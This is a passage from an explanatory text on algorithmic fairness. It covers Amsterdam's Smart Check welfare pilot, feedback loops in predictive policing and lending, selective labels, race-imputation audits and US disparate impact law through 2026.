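The first test, in May 2022, showed that leaving out nationality and gender hadn't removed their influence. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

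The developers then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had contained meaningful errors and more weight to Western applicants with such errors. Suppose 100 of 200 non-Western applicants had made errors. If each of those 100 counts as 0.6 of a person, the model learns from an error rate of 60 in 160, or 37.5%, instead of 50%. Nationality wasn't an input, so the reweighting could only work through characteristics that were more common in one group, and it also affected anyone else who shared them.

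After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch nationals equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal rates by nationality could still hide unfairness to groups such as migrant women.

The pilot ran from April to July 2023, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The city promised that one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide. Staff would also get training and instructions not to trust the model too much.

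Smart Check assessed nearly 1,600 applications, and the results contradicted the earlier tests. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Lighthouse Reports found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city hadn't checked for. To protect applicants' privacy, city staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned only totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains.

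The reversal may have happened because the developers balanced the model on people the city had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered new applicants. Chance may also have contributed, since far fewer than 1,600 people were wrongly flagged in each group.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project's manager had wanted about another year of testing, but accepted that the city couldn't be certain the model didn't discriminate. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

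Stopping the pilot kept a faulty model out of use, but it left screening to caseworkers, and the city's own analysis had found them to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claims made before the pilot that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally.

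### When many organizations use one model

A caseworker's bias affects only the cases they handle, while a vendor can sell the same hiring or credit model to hundreds of firms. Suppose qualified people apply to five firms, and each firm wrongly rejects 20% of those from group A and 40% of those from group B.

| Qualified applicants whom all five firms reject | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The firms' mistakes are unrelated | 0.03% | 1% |
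| The firms share one model and one cut-off | 20% | 40% |

Nearly every qualified applicant gets through somewhere when firms' mistakes are unrelated, but applying to more firms doesn't help when they all share a model. Each firm's error rates are the same in both rows, so an audit of any one firm would not reveal the difference. Even if firms sharing a model set different cut-offs, they all reject everyone who scores below the lowest one.

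To measure how often systems fail the same people, researchers take the share of people whom every system fails and divide it by the share expected if the systems' mistakes were unrelated. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that models trained on the same data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. Building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

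Systems from different vendors can make the same mistakes. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems for text, images and speech on 11 datasets and found cases that every available system got wrong. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. For images of skin conditions, analyzing several models together revealed racial disparities that didn't appear in doctors' judgments.

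These studies counted shared errors on test data, not rejections by real employers or lenders, so they don't show how many people are shut out of work or credit because firms use the same vendor. Measuring this would require linking each applicant's results across firms. A vendor could reduce the risk by giving its customers different models of about equal accuracy, so that an applicant wrongly rejected by one model would be less likely to be rejected by every firm.

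## Models whose decisions produce their next training data

A model's decisions can determine which data its builders have when they next train it. A lender finds out whether its borrowers repay, but never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

### Mistakes that stay hidden

Suppose a lender wants at least a 70% chance of repayment, and 80% of the people in group B would repay. The lender makes ten trial loans to members of B and stops lending to the group if six or fewer are repaid. Chance alone would lead the lender to stop 12% of the time. With 100 trial loans and the same 70% standard, this would happen less than 1% of the time, so small groups are at greater risk of being wrongly cut off.

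The opposite mistake corrects itself. If only 60% of the group would repay but the trial loans go well, the lender keeps lending, sees the defaults and revises its estimate. After wrongly rejecting a group, the lender makes no new loans to it and so gets no new evidence.

Selection can also mislead a model when the person deciding knows something the records leave out. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and a judge releases the 50 whose families come to court. Of those, 10% are arrested again, while 40% of the other 50 would have been if released. A model trained on the released defendants predicts 10% for everyone with that file, although the true average is 25%. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such hidden factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. The error can favor any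 racial group. For example, if judges release Black defendants only when they seem especially safe, the model will underestimate the risk of the Black defendants they detain.

### How patrols create crime records

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have recorded 55 incidents in the first and 45 in the second. Police record crime only where they patrol, and the whole force finds ten incidents a day. The table shows the first district's share of all records under two ways of assigning patrols.

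| Days | All patrols go to the district with more records | Patrols follow each district's share of records (expected result) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 78% | 55% |
| 100 | 96% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 55% |

Sending every patrol to the district with the higher count widens a small gap until nearly all recorded incidents come from that district. Sending patrols in proportion to the counts never corrects the original gap, though it looks more reasonable. If the counts start at 55 and 45, and police find 5.5 incidents in the first district and 4.5 in the second on the first day, the totals become 60.5 and 49.5, and the first district still has 55% of the records. A forecast of 55% would also seem accurate, because 55% of new records would come from that district.

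### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, for signs of such a loop. The algorithm uses the places and times of earlier incidents to predict where police will record crime.

Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys measure drug use without depending on the police. They combined a national survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But in police records, two largely non-White, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places.

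The researchers ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have sent extra patrols to Black residents' neighborhoods at about twice the rate of White residents' neighborhoods, although estimated drug use was similar. This disparity came from the existing records, before any feedback. The researchers then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those incidents to its data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other areas kept growing.

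### Drawing balls from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains such loops mathematically, using an urn of red and black balls. Each red ball stands for an incident recorded in one district, and each black ball for an incident recorded in another. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same color.

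When the districts have equal crime, the correct share of red balls is 50%, but the urn does not reliably reach it. The share eventually settles at a random level that depends on the starting counts. With 55 red and 45 black balls, it will most likely settle between 45% and 65%. With one ball of each color, every final share is equally likely.

When crime rates differ even slightly, the urn ends up with almost all its balls in one color. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, although its fair share is 52%. This can take a very long time, however. If each district starts with 50 records, the second district's share typically reaches 60% only after about 7,200 records. The result therefore predicts the direction of the error better than its size in any given year.

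The loop runs faster when old records drop out, as they do in PredPol's method. Ensign and colleagues removed 1% of the balls in their urn model each day and used Lum and Isaac's Oakland data for the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulations it eventually received all of them.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because residents report crimes regardless of where police patrol. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the error shrank but didn't disappear. Their formula implies that the area with more crime would then get about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%.

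Their correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover, dropping a larger share from districts that police visit more often. If 90% of patrols go to one of two equally criminal districts, officers might find 90 incidents there and 10 in the other. Keeping 10% of the first and 90% of the second leaves nine from each. In the 55-and-45 example, with patrols sent in proportion, this correction would lower the first district's expected share to about 53% after ten days and 51% after 100. Because the correction filters the data, a police department could use it without changing the forecasting software. In simulations with PredPol's method, the corrected forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct level.

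The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate in every district they visit. If they search people more aggressively in one district, the correction leaves the extra incidents in the data. Resident reports can be skewed too, since people who distrust the police may not call them.

### How well the simulations match real policing

One objection to the Oakland study is that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime, and uses crime reports instead of arrests. Lum replies in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data included incidents that didn't lead to an arrest, and that any records shaped by uneven policing or reporting would cause the same problem. Lum is right that the same mechanism would operate, but its strength depends on the crime, because victims usually report a burglary themselves, whereas police find most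 drug possession by looking for it.

Critics also point out that people don't always use drugs at home, where the study placed their drug use. Lum answers that most drug use happens indoors, and that the feedback result doesn't depend on the map of drug use. The result still relies on an assumed 20% increase in discoveries, which nobody measured. Neither simulation allows for patrols deterring crime. Deterrence could lower the count in a heavily patrolled district and weaken the feedback loop.

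Evidence from deployed systems is limited. The Markup (2021) noted that few independent studies existed because companies didn't release their raw data, and that Lum and Isaac had not used actual PredPol forecasts.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomized trial of real patrols in Los Angeles. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when officers followed the algorithm's map and days when they followed a human analyst's. Two of the three researchers had helped develop PredPol's method. The trial is evidence that the software didn't make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did, but it can't show that either map was fair, since both relied on police records. It was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because arrests from both kinds of day went into the same records.

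### When a loan makes a borrower worse off

Decisions can change people as well as records. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied how lending rules affect a group's later credit scores. In their main example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

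75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

This is positive only when p is greater than two thirds. Below that, a loan lowers the borrower's expected score.

Suppose a bank earns $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $400 on each default, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. Of every 100 applicants in group B, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to the applicants most likely to repay.

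| Share of B approved | Average score change across the whole group | Bank's profit per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | $1,000 |
| 50% | +12.8 | −$500 |
| 60% | +6.8 | −$2,500 |
| 80% | −5.3 | −$6,500 |

A bank that only wants profit approves 20% of group B. Approving somewhat more would help the group, but approving 80% would leave it worse off than if it received no loans.

Statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates, can push the bank that far. Suppose group A is nine times as large as group B, and 80% of A's members have a 95% chance of repaying while the rest are poor risks. Lowering both groups' approval rate from 80% to 79% would save the bank $200 in B but cost it $675 in A. The bank therefore keeps lending to 80% of each group, and B's average score falls.

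Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2003 American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score. Equal true positive rates had about the same effect as maximizing profit and did not lower it. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the rules lowered the average, because the bank was so cautious that it didn't lend too much even with equal approval rates.

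Several assumptions drive these results:

- The bank is more cautious than the borrower should be. This is why maximizing profit never lowers a group's average score in the model. It may not hold for a lender that earns high fees from people who later default.
- A refusal does no harm. If being refused cost people 15 points, a loan would be better than a refusal for anyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying.
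- The score measures well-being. Someone who borrows to move to a safer area may be glad of the loan even if their score later drops.
- The bank knows the true chance of repayment. If people in B with an estimated chance of 60% actually have a chance of 80%, lending to them raises their expected score by 30 points instead of lowering it by 15.

The last assumption matters most for discrimination, because a lender with selective labels may have underestimated group B's likelihood of repaying for years. Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules are more likely to help a group when the bank underestimates it. Their model therefore supports finding out what happens to borrowers before imposing parity, but it is a weak argument against parity where the estimates are biased.

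They also suggest setting the approval rate directly by its effect on the disadvantaged group, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would approve 50% of B, which gives the largest average gain but earns the bank $1,500 less per 100 applicants than maximizing profit would.

### Interviewing unfamiliar candidates

An employer that interviews only the kinds of people it has hired before faces the same problem as the lender. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared two ways of choosing whom to interview, using 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science at a large American company. The company rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés.

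The first model predicted the chance that an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and selected those with the highest predictions. The second added an exploration bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction.

Suppose an applicant resembles hundreds of earlier candidates and has a predicted chance of 15%, with an uncertainty of one percentage point. Another has an unusual background, a predicted chance of 10% and an uncertainty of five points. The first scores 17.0 and the second 19.8, so the second gets the interview. As results come in for people with similar backgrounds, the uncertainty and the bonus both shrink. If those people do badly in interviews, the model stops favoring them.

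Both models started with records from 2016 and 2017, then chose among later applicants and updated themselves as they went. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants.

| | Company's recruiters | Model without a bonus | Model with a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of people selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of people selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

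The bonus lowered the hiring rate by about five percentage points, though the exploring model still did far better than the recruiters. The model had no diversity target. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the hiring rate declined slightly. Adding a quota to the ordinary model did worse, and only about 10% of those selected were likely to be hired. One reason is that applications arrive continuously, so a quota can force a firm to pick weak candidates one week and pass over strong ones the next.

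The hiring rates are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants would have done in interviews they never had. Li and colleagues inferred the missing results from similar applicants who were interviewed. This method would fail if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that weren't in the data, so the researchers checked for this by comparing strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. Applicants picked by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters weren't spotting such weaknesses.

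But the company's own hiring decisions defined success, so any prejudice among its interviewers would carry over into both models. The researchers had job performance ratings for only 180 hires, and they saw no clear sign of either model learning during the 16 months they studied. In a simulation where Black applicants' chances of being hired rose over time, the exploring model detected the change much sooner, because the other model rarely selected Black applicants.

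### Random samples of decisions

The most direct remedy is to accept a small random sample of the people a model would reject and record the outcomes. An organization should start this when it launches the model, before the records become one-sided. Police can likewise send some patrols to districts chosen at random, and tax agencies already audit random taxpayers for research.

Suppose a lender rejects 10,000 people a year who have, on average, a 60% chance of repaying. It approves 200 of them at random, earning $1,000 on each repaid loan and losing $4,000 on each default, for an expected net loss of $200,000. The sample gives the repayment rate to within about seven percentage points, but if only 30 of the loans go to a small minority, the margin of error for that group is about 18 points. The lender may need to sample that group more heavily, which means using the protected attribute.

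Some of the borrowers will default and end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. Smaller loans or lenient terms would reduce that harm. Random release from jail is much harder to justify, because the victims of any new crimes never agreed to take part. Random inspections burden people nobody suspects, although everyone has the same chance of being picked.

### Exploration bonuses

Once a system is running, the organization can use a bonus to direct its experiments toward the people it knows least about. It usually learns more per decision this way than by choosing at random. Some selections will be weaker, especially early on, and the method works only if the model estimates its own uncertainty reasonably well.

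A candidate can also lose an interview to someone with a lower predicted chance of success because the employer wants information. This is easier to defend for an interview, which takes a few hours of an unsuccessful candidate's time, than for a loan that can end in default. If race is an input, part of the bonus may depend directly on an applicant's race, which raises a legal problem even when nobody intended to favor a group.

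### Correcting for selection

Organizations that can't experiment can try to adjust the records they have. If recruiters interviewed half of the applicants from familiar colleges and a tenth of the others, each interviewee from a familiar college can count as two people and each of the other interviewees as ten.

Weighting the labeled data fails when some kinds of people had no chance of selection. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), point out that people whom experts always reject never appear in the labeled data, so no weighting can represent them. They propose using experts' consistent judgments to supply some of the missing labels. If the experts share a prejudice, though, this method would record their prejudiced judgments as true labels.

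Differences between decision-makers can help researchers deal with missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes a method called contraction. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants while another releases 70. Researchers can take the first judge's 90, remove the 20 whom the model rates as riskiest, and compare the outcomes of the remaining 70 with those of the second judge's 70. These outcomes are known because all of these defendants were released. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* used the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct risk predictions. The corrected predictions were more accurate and no longer differed between White and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

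Without such differences, the data may support only a wide range of estimates. If a lender approves 60% of a group and 90% of those borrowers repay, the repayment rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that measures of accuracy and fairness are also generally limited to a range when decision-makers saw information that the records lack, and that a single figure requires further assumptions. Correction avoids experimenting on new applicants, but an organization can choose the assumptions that make its past rejections look justified.

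### Monitoring groups over time

Because feedback loops develop gradually, a single test before launch will miss them. For each group, a lender can track the approval rate, the repayment rate near the cut-off and the number of new outcomes recorded. A falling number of outcomes is an early warning that the lender is losing the data needed to correct the model. Police departments need a comparison from outside their own records, such as a survey of crime victims, because a forecast can match those records perfectly while both are wrong.

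Monitoring should also cover what happens to the people selected. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a training method that uses records of these later effects, so builders don't have to assume a formula like the one for credit scores. But builders may wait years for the results of a loan, and they need data on protected attributes to compare groups. A lender could check credit records to see whether people it refused repaid loans elsewhere, though they may not want a company that rejected them to keep tracking their finances.

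## Testing a system for discrimination and answering for it in law

A company that tracks its decisions by group still has to judge when a gap between groups is large enough to matter. Regulators and courts use a few simple tests for this, and discrimination law then determines who has to justify the gap and how.

### A basic test

A test of a hiring model might go as follows:

1. Define the decision and the pool, such as who gets an interview among everyone who applied for similar jobs that year.
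2. Calculate each group's selection rate at the cut-off the employer actually uses.
3. If there are trustworthy records of who was qualified, calculate each group's true and false positive rates as well.
4. Divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of a disparity.
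5. Check whether chance could explain the gap.
6. Repeat the comparison for combinations of groups, such as Black women.

People excluded before they could apply don't appear in these figures. If a platform showed the job ad mostly to men, the model may be fair to the women who applied even though few women saw the ad. The result also depends on which decision is tested. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), Black candidates failed a state agency's written test at a disproportionate rate, but the agency promoted enough of the Black candidates who passed to balance the final result. The US Supreme Court ruled that this balance did not excuse the test.

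For step 5, testers often calculate

z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)],

where p_A and p_B are the selection rates, n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If both groups really have the same chance of selection, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

| Applicants in each group | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | z | Chance of a gap this large if the groups have equal chances |
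|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 35% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 34% |
| 200 | 50% | 35% | 0.70 | 3.03 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 48% | 0.96 | 2.83 | 0.5% |

With 20 applicants in each group, the employer fails the four-fifths rule but passes the significance test. Selecting one more person from B would raise the ratio to 0.80. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 15 percentage points in B's favor to 45 in A's, so this sample can't show whether the model discriminates. With 10,000 in each group, the employer passes the four-fifths rule but fails the significance test, because even a small gap is too large to attribute to chance. The 1978 guidelines allow for both situations, so a ratio above or below 0.8 is not conclusive.

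The four-fifths rule also compares only selection rates, so an employer with a low cut-off can pass while rejecting one group twice as often as the other, as in the earlier example of moving a single cut-off.

Testing combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, can reveal gaps that testing each attribute separately would miss. Suppose 100 people in each of four groups apply, and the employer selects 40 White men, 60 White women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. The selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but Black women are selected only two thirds as often as Black men. But checking more groups also produces more false alarms. In 20 independent comparisons with no real gaps, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Testers can reduce this risk by using a stricter threshold for significance or by checking a surprising result on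 new applicants.

### When nobody has recorded race

US rules generally prevent lenders from collecting data on applicants' race, except for mortgage applications, as Xin, Hooker and Huang explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026). Auditors therefore often infer race from names and addresses. Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers and a New York insurance circular both contemplate inferring protected attributes this way.

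The usual method gives each racial group r a weight of

P(r | surname) × P(first name | r) × P(neighborhood | r),

then divides by the total for all groups. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, and Black people are three times as likely as others to live in that neighborhood. The weights are 0.4 × 2 × 3 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 for everyone else, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 2.4/3.0, or 80%.

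The method assumes that surnames and neighborhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption is rarely exactly true, because relatives who share a surname often live near each other.

### Putting bounds on a disparity

Elzayn and colleagues used these estimates in their tax-audit study without assigning anyone to a single race. They calculated the disparity in two ways. Under conditions they could check, one overestimates the disparity and the other underestimates it. The invented figures below show how this works.

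| Estimated chance of being Black | Black taxpayers audited | Other taxpayers audited | Everyone audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (800 Black taxpayers, 200 others) | 6% | 3% | 5.4% |
| 20% (200 Black taxpayers, 800 others) | 4% | 1% | 1.6% |

The IRS would have audited 5.6% of Black taxpayers and 1.4% of others, a gap of 4.2 percentage points. But researchers who don't know the taxpayers' race can see only the last column.

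One method counts each person in the upper row as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black taxpayer, and does the reverse in the lower row. This gives audit rates of 4.6% for Black taxpayers and 2.4% for others, a gap of 2.3 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. The method underestimates the gap because Black taxpayers are audited more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated chance of being Black.

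The other method fits a straight line through the audit rates. The rates differ by 3.8 points across a 60-point difference in the estimated chance of being Black, so the line gives a gap of 3.8/0.6 = 6.3 points between a 0% chance and a 100% chance. This estimate is too high because, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated chance of being Black are audited more often. When both patterns hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

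The researchers checked for these patterns by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that include self-reported race, and they found both. The two methods put the nationwide gap in audit rates between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. This approach assumes the patterns also hold outside North Carolina. An alternative that assumes less gave a range too wide to show whether Black taxpayers were audited more or less often.

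### Imputed race in a regression

Many audits instead assign each person to their likeliest race and use regression to compare groups while adjusting for other factors. Xin and colleagues show that this changes what the audit measures. Ignoring chance variation, the average outcome for people labeled as group j is

(n₁ⱼβ₁ + n₂ⱼβ₂ + …) / nⱼ,

where β₁ is the true average for group 1, n₁ⱼ is the number of people from group 1 labeled as j, and nⱼ is everyone labeled as j. Each imputed group is therefore a mixture, which usually makes groups look more alike than they are.

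The researchers tested this on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, using average car insurance prices for a standard driver with each voter's age, sex and postal area. The imputation labeled 32% of Black voters as White, and 26% of the people it labeled as Black were not Black. The table shows how much more each group would pay per month than White voters.

| Group | With self-reported race | Expected from mixing alone | With imputed race |
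|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

The measured gap between Black and White voters grew when race was imputed, although mixing alone would have shrunk every gap. It grew because the imputation's errors are related to price, since both the imputation and insurance prices depend on where people live. After adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with imputed race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

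These prices vary only by location, age and sex, so the data are especially vulnerable to errors related to location. Imputation may distort an audit less when the outcome being audited depends less on location. But an auditor can't assume that the true disparity is at least as large as the one calculated with imputation, and it helps to check the method on a sample of people whose race is known.

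### Equal rates for imputed groups

Imputed attributes are even less reliable for correcting a disparity than for measuring one. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, the imputation labels 80% of each group correctly, and an employer selects 500 people from each imputed group.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled A (800 from A, 200 from B) | 440 | 60 | 500 |
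| Labeled B (200 from A, 800 from B) | 140 | 360 | 500 |
| Everyone | 580 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 1,000 |

The ratio is 1.00 for the imputed groups but 0.72 for the true ones, which fails the four-fifths rule. Within each imputed group, the model still selects people from A at a higher rate than people from B, perhaps because its inputs contain information about group membership that names and addresses don't. The ratio would also be 1.00 for the true groups if the employer selected people from A and B at the same rate within each imputed group, but nobody can check this without knowing the true groups.

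Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues report in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) that corrections based on a guess at each person's group generally fail to achieve statistical parity. In their illustration, such a correction left the original gap between groups in place. Their method instead uses each person's estimated probability of belonging to a group, and it made the groups' predictions similar. Builders still need some records of true group membership to estimate those probabilities.

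### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more without adequate justification, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), in which a company required diplomas and test scores that had not been shown to predict job performance. In 1991, Congress wrote the rules for these claims into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

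A disparate impact claim under Title VII has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

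The choice of target matters most in step 2. An employer that defends a model by showing that it accurately predicts supervisors' ratings also needs evidence that those ratings reflect performance.

The existence of many equally accurate models matters most in step 3. Someone who can retrain the employer's model may find an alternative, but applicants rarely have the model or its data. An employer that searched for alternatives before launch has better evidence that no good one was available.

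### When a correction is itself disparate treatment

An employer that responds to a disparity can be sued by the people its response disadvantages. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court considered New Haven's decision to discard the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But it also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

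Whether an employer can lawfully correct for bias seems to depend on both when and how it does so. Replacing biased ratings with a better measure of performance is easy to defend, because the employer would have a reason to do it even if race were irrelevant. Adding points to applicants' test scores because of their race is the clearest violation, because the ban on separate cut-offs for hiring tests also covers it.

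Choosing one of two equally accurate models because it has a smaller racial gap is harder to classify. Critics can argue that the employer chose the model for its racial effects, and that some people lost an interview as a result. Defenders can answer that the chosen model treats identical applications identically, and that nobody is entitled to be scored by the model the employer didn't use. The defense is strongest if the employer compares models before scoring real applicants. Switching models after seeing who would be hired looks much more like what New Haven did.

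In decisions from 1979 and 1987, the Supreme Court also allowed some voluntary affirmative action by employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, but the law firm Husch Blackwell points out that only the Supreme Court can overturn those decisions.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

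In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability. The EEOC then told staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact liability from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026) notes that the department linked its next step, a legal opinion on Title VII, to the same order.

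The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. The government lawyers objected that employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent, and would feel pressure to make decisions based on race. They would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

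*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes how the DOJ's opinion would change each step of a disparate impact claim. The applicant would need stronger proof that the practice itself caused the disparity. The employer would only have to show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. Any alternative the applicant proposes would have to be as effective as the employer's practice.

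Almost any model that predicts something useful would meet that standard. If the same standard applied to health care, the hospital could defend its algorithm by saying that predicting costs helps control spending. The requirement that an alternative be "equally effective" could also be very strict. In the earlier example of four lending models, the lender could argue that the model with the smaller gap was less effective because it made four more mistakes per 1,000 applicants, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

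Law firms disagree about which agencies the opinion binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green says it binds only the EEOC. The opinion doesn't bind courts or amend Title VII, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims remain available. As of December 2026, an American employer is therefore less likely to face a federal investigation over a disparity but can still face a lawsuit.

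### Arguments about disparate impact liability

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. An employer that fears a lawsuit may use racial quotas in hiring to avoid one, which would mean treating some applicants worse because of their race. Opponents also think it is unfair to hold an employer responsible for disparities caused by poor schools or other disadvantages it didn't create.

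The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson wrote a reply to the opinion, and Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) reprints the abstract. They argue that Title VII doesn't require employers to hire in proportion to race, and that the opinion offers no evidence that the law forces employers to discriminate. They say the law removes arbitrary and unjustified barriers, as Congress intended. Husch Blackwell reports that a group of former EEOC leaders also called the opinion legally flawed and warned that it could mislead employers.

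Machine learning strengthens the case for disparate impact liability because it often causes harm that nobody intended. Neither the IRS's selection system nor the hospital's algorithm used race. A rule that covered only intentional discrimination would have given nobody a reason to examine what those systems predicted.

The worry about hiring by numbers also has some support, because an employer can easily retrain a model until its ratio reaches 0.8 without checking whether the model got any better at finding good workers. The legal test discourages this better than the four-fifths rule alone, because it lets an employer keep a justified practice unless someone finds an alternative that serves the same purpose. The objection is therefore stronger against treating 0.8 as a target than against disparate impact liability in general.

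### State and city rules

Several states have kept or expanded disparate impact liability while the federal government retreated. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on it in December 2025, which cover automated hiring tools, and Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest earlier that year. Some places also have specific rules for automated employment decisions:

| Place | Rule | In force since |
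|---|---|---|
| New York City | Employers must get an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools each year, publish a summary and notify candidates | 2023 |
| California | Discrimination rules explicitly cover automated decisions, and employers must keep related records for four years | October 2025 |
| Illinois | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use postal codes as a stand-in for protected attributes | January 2026 |
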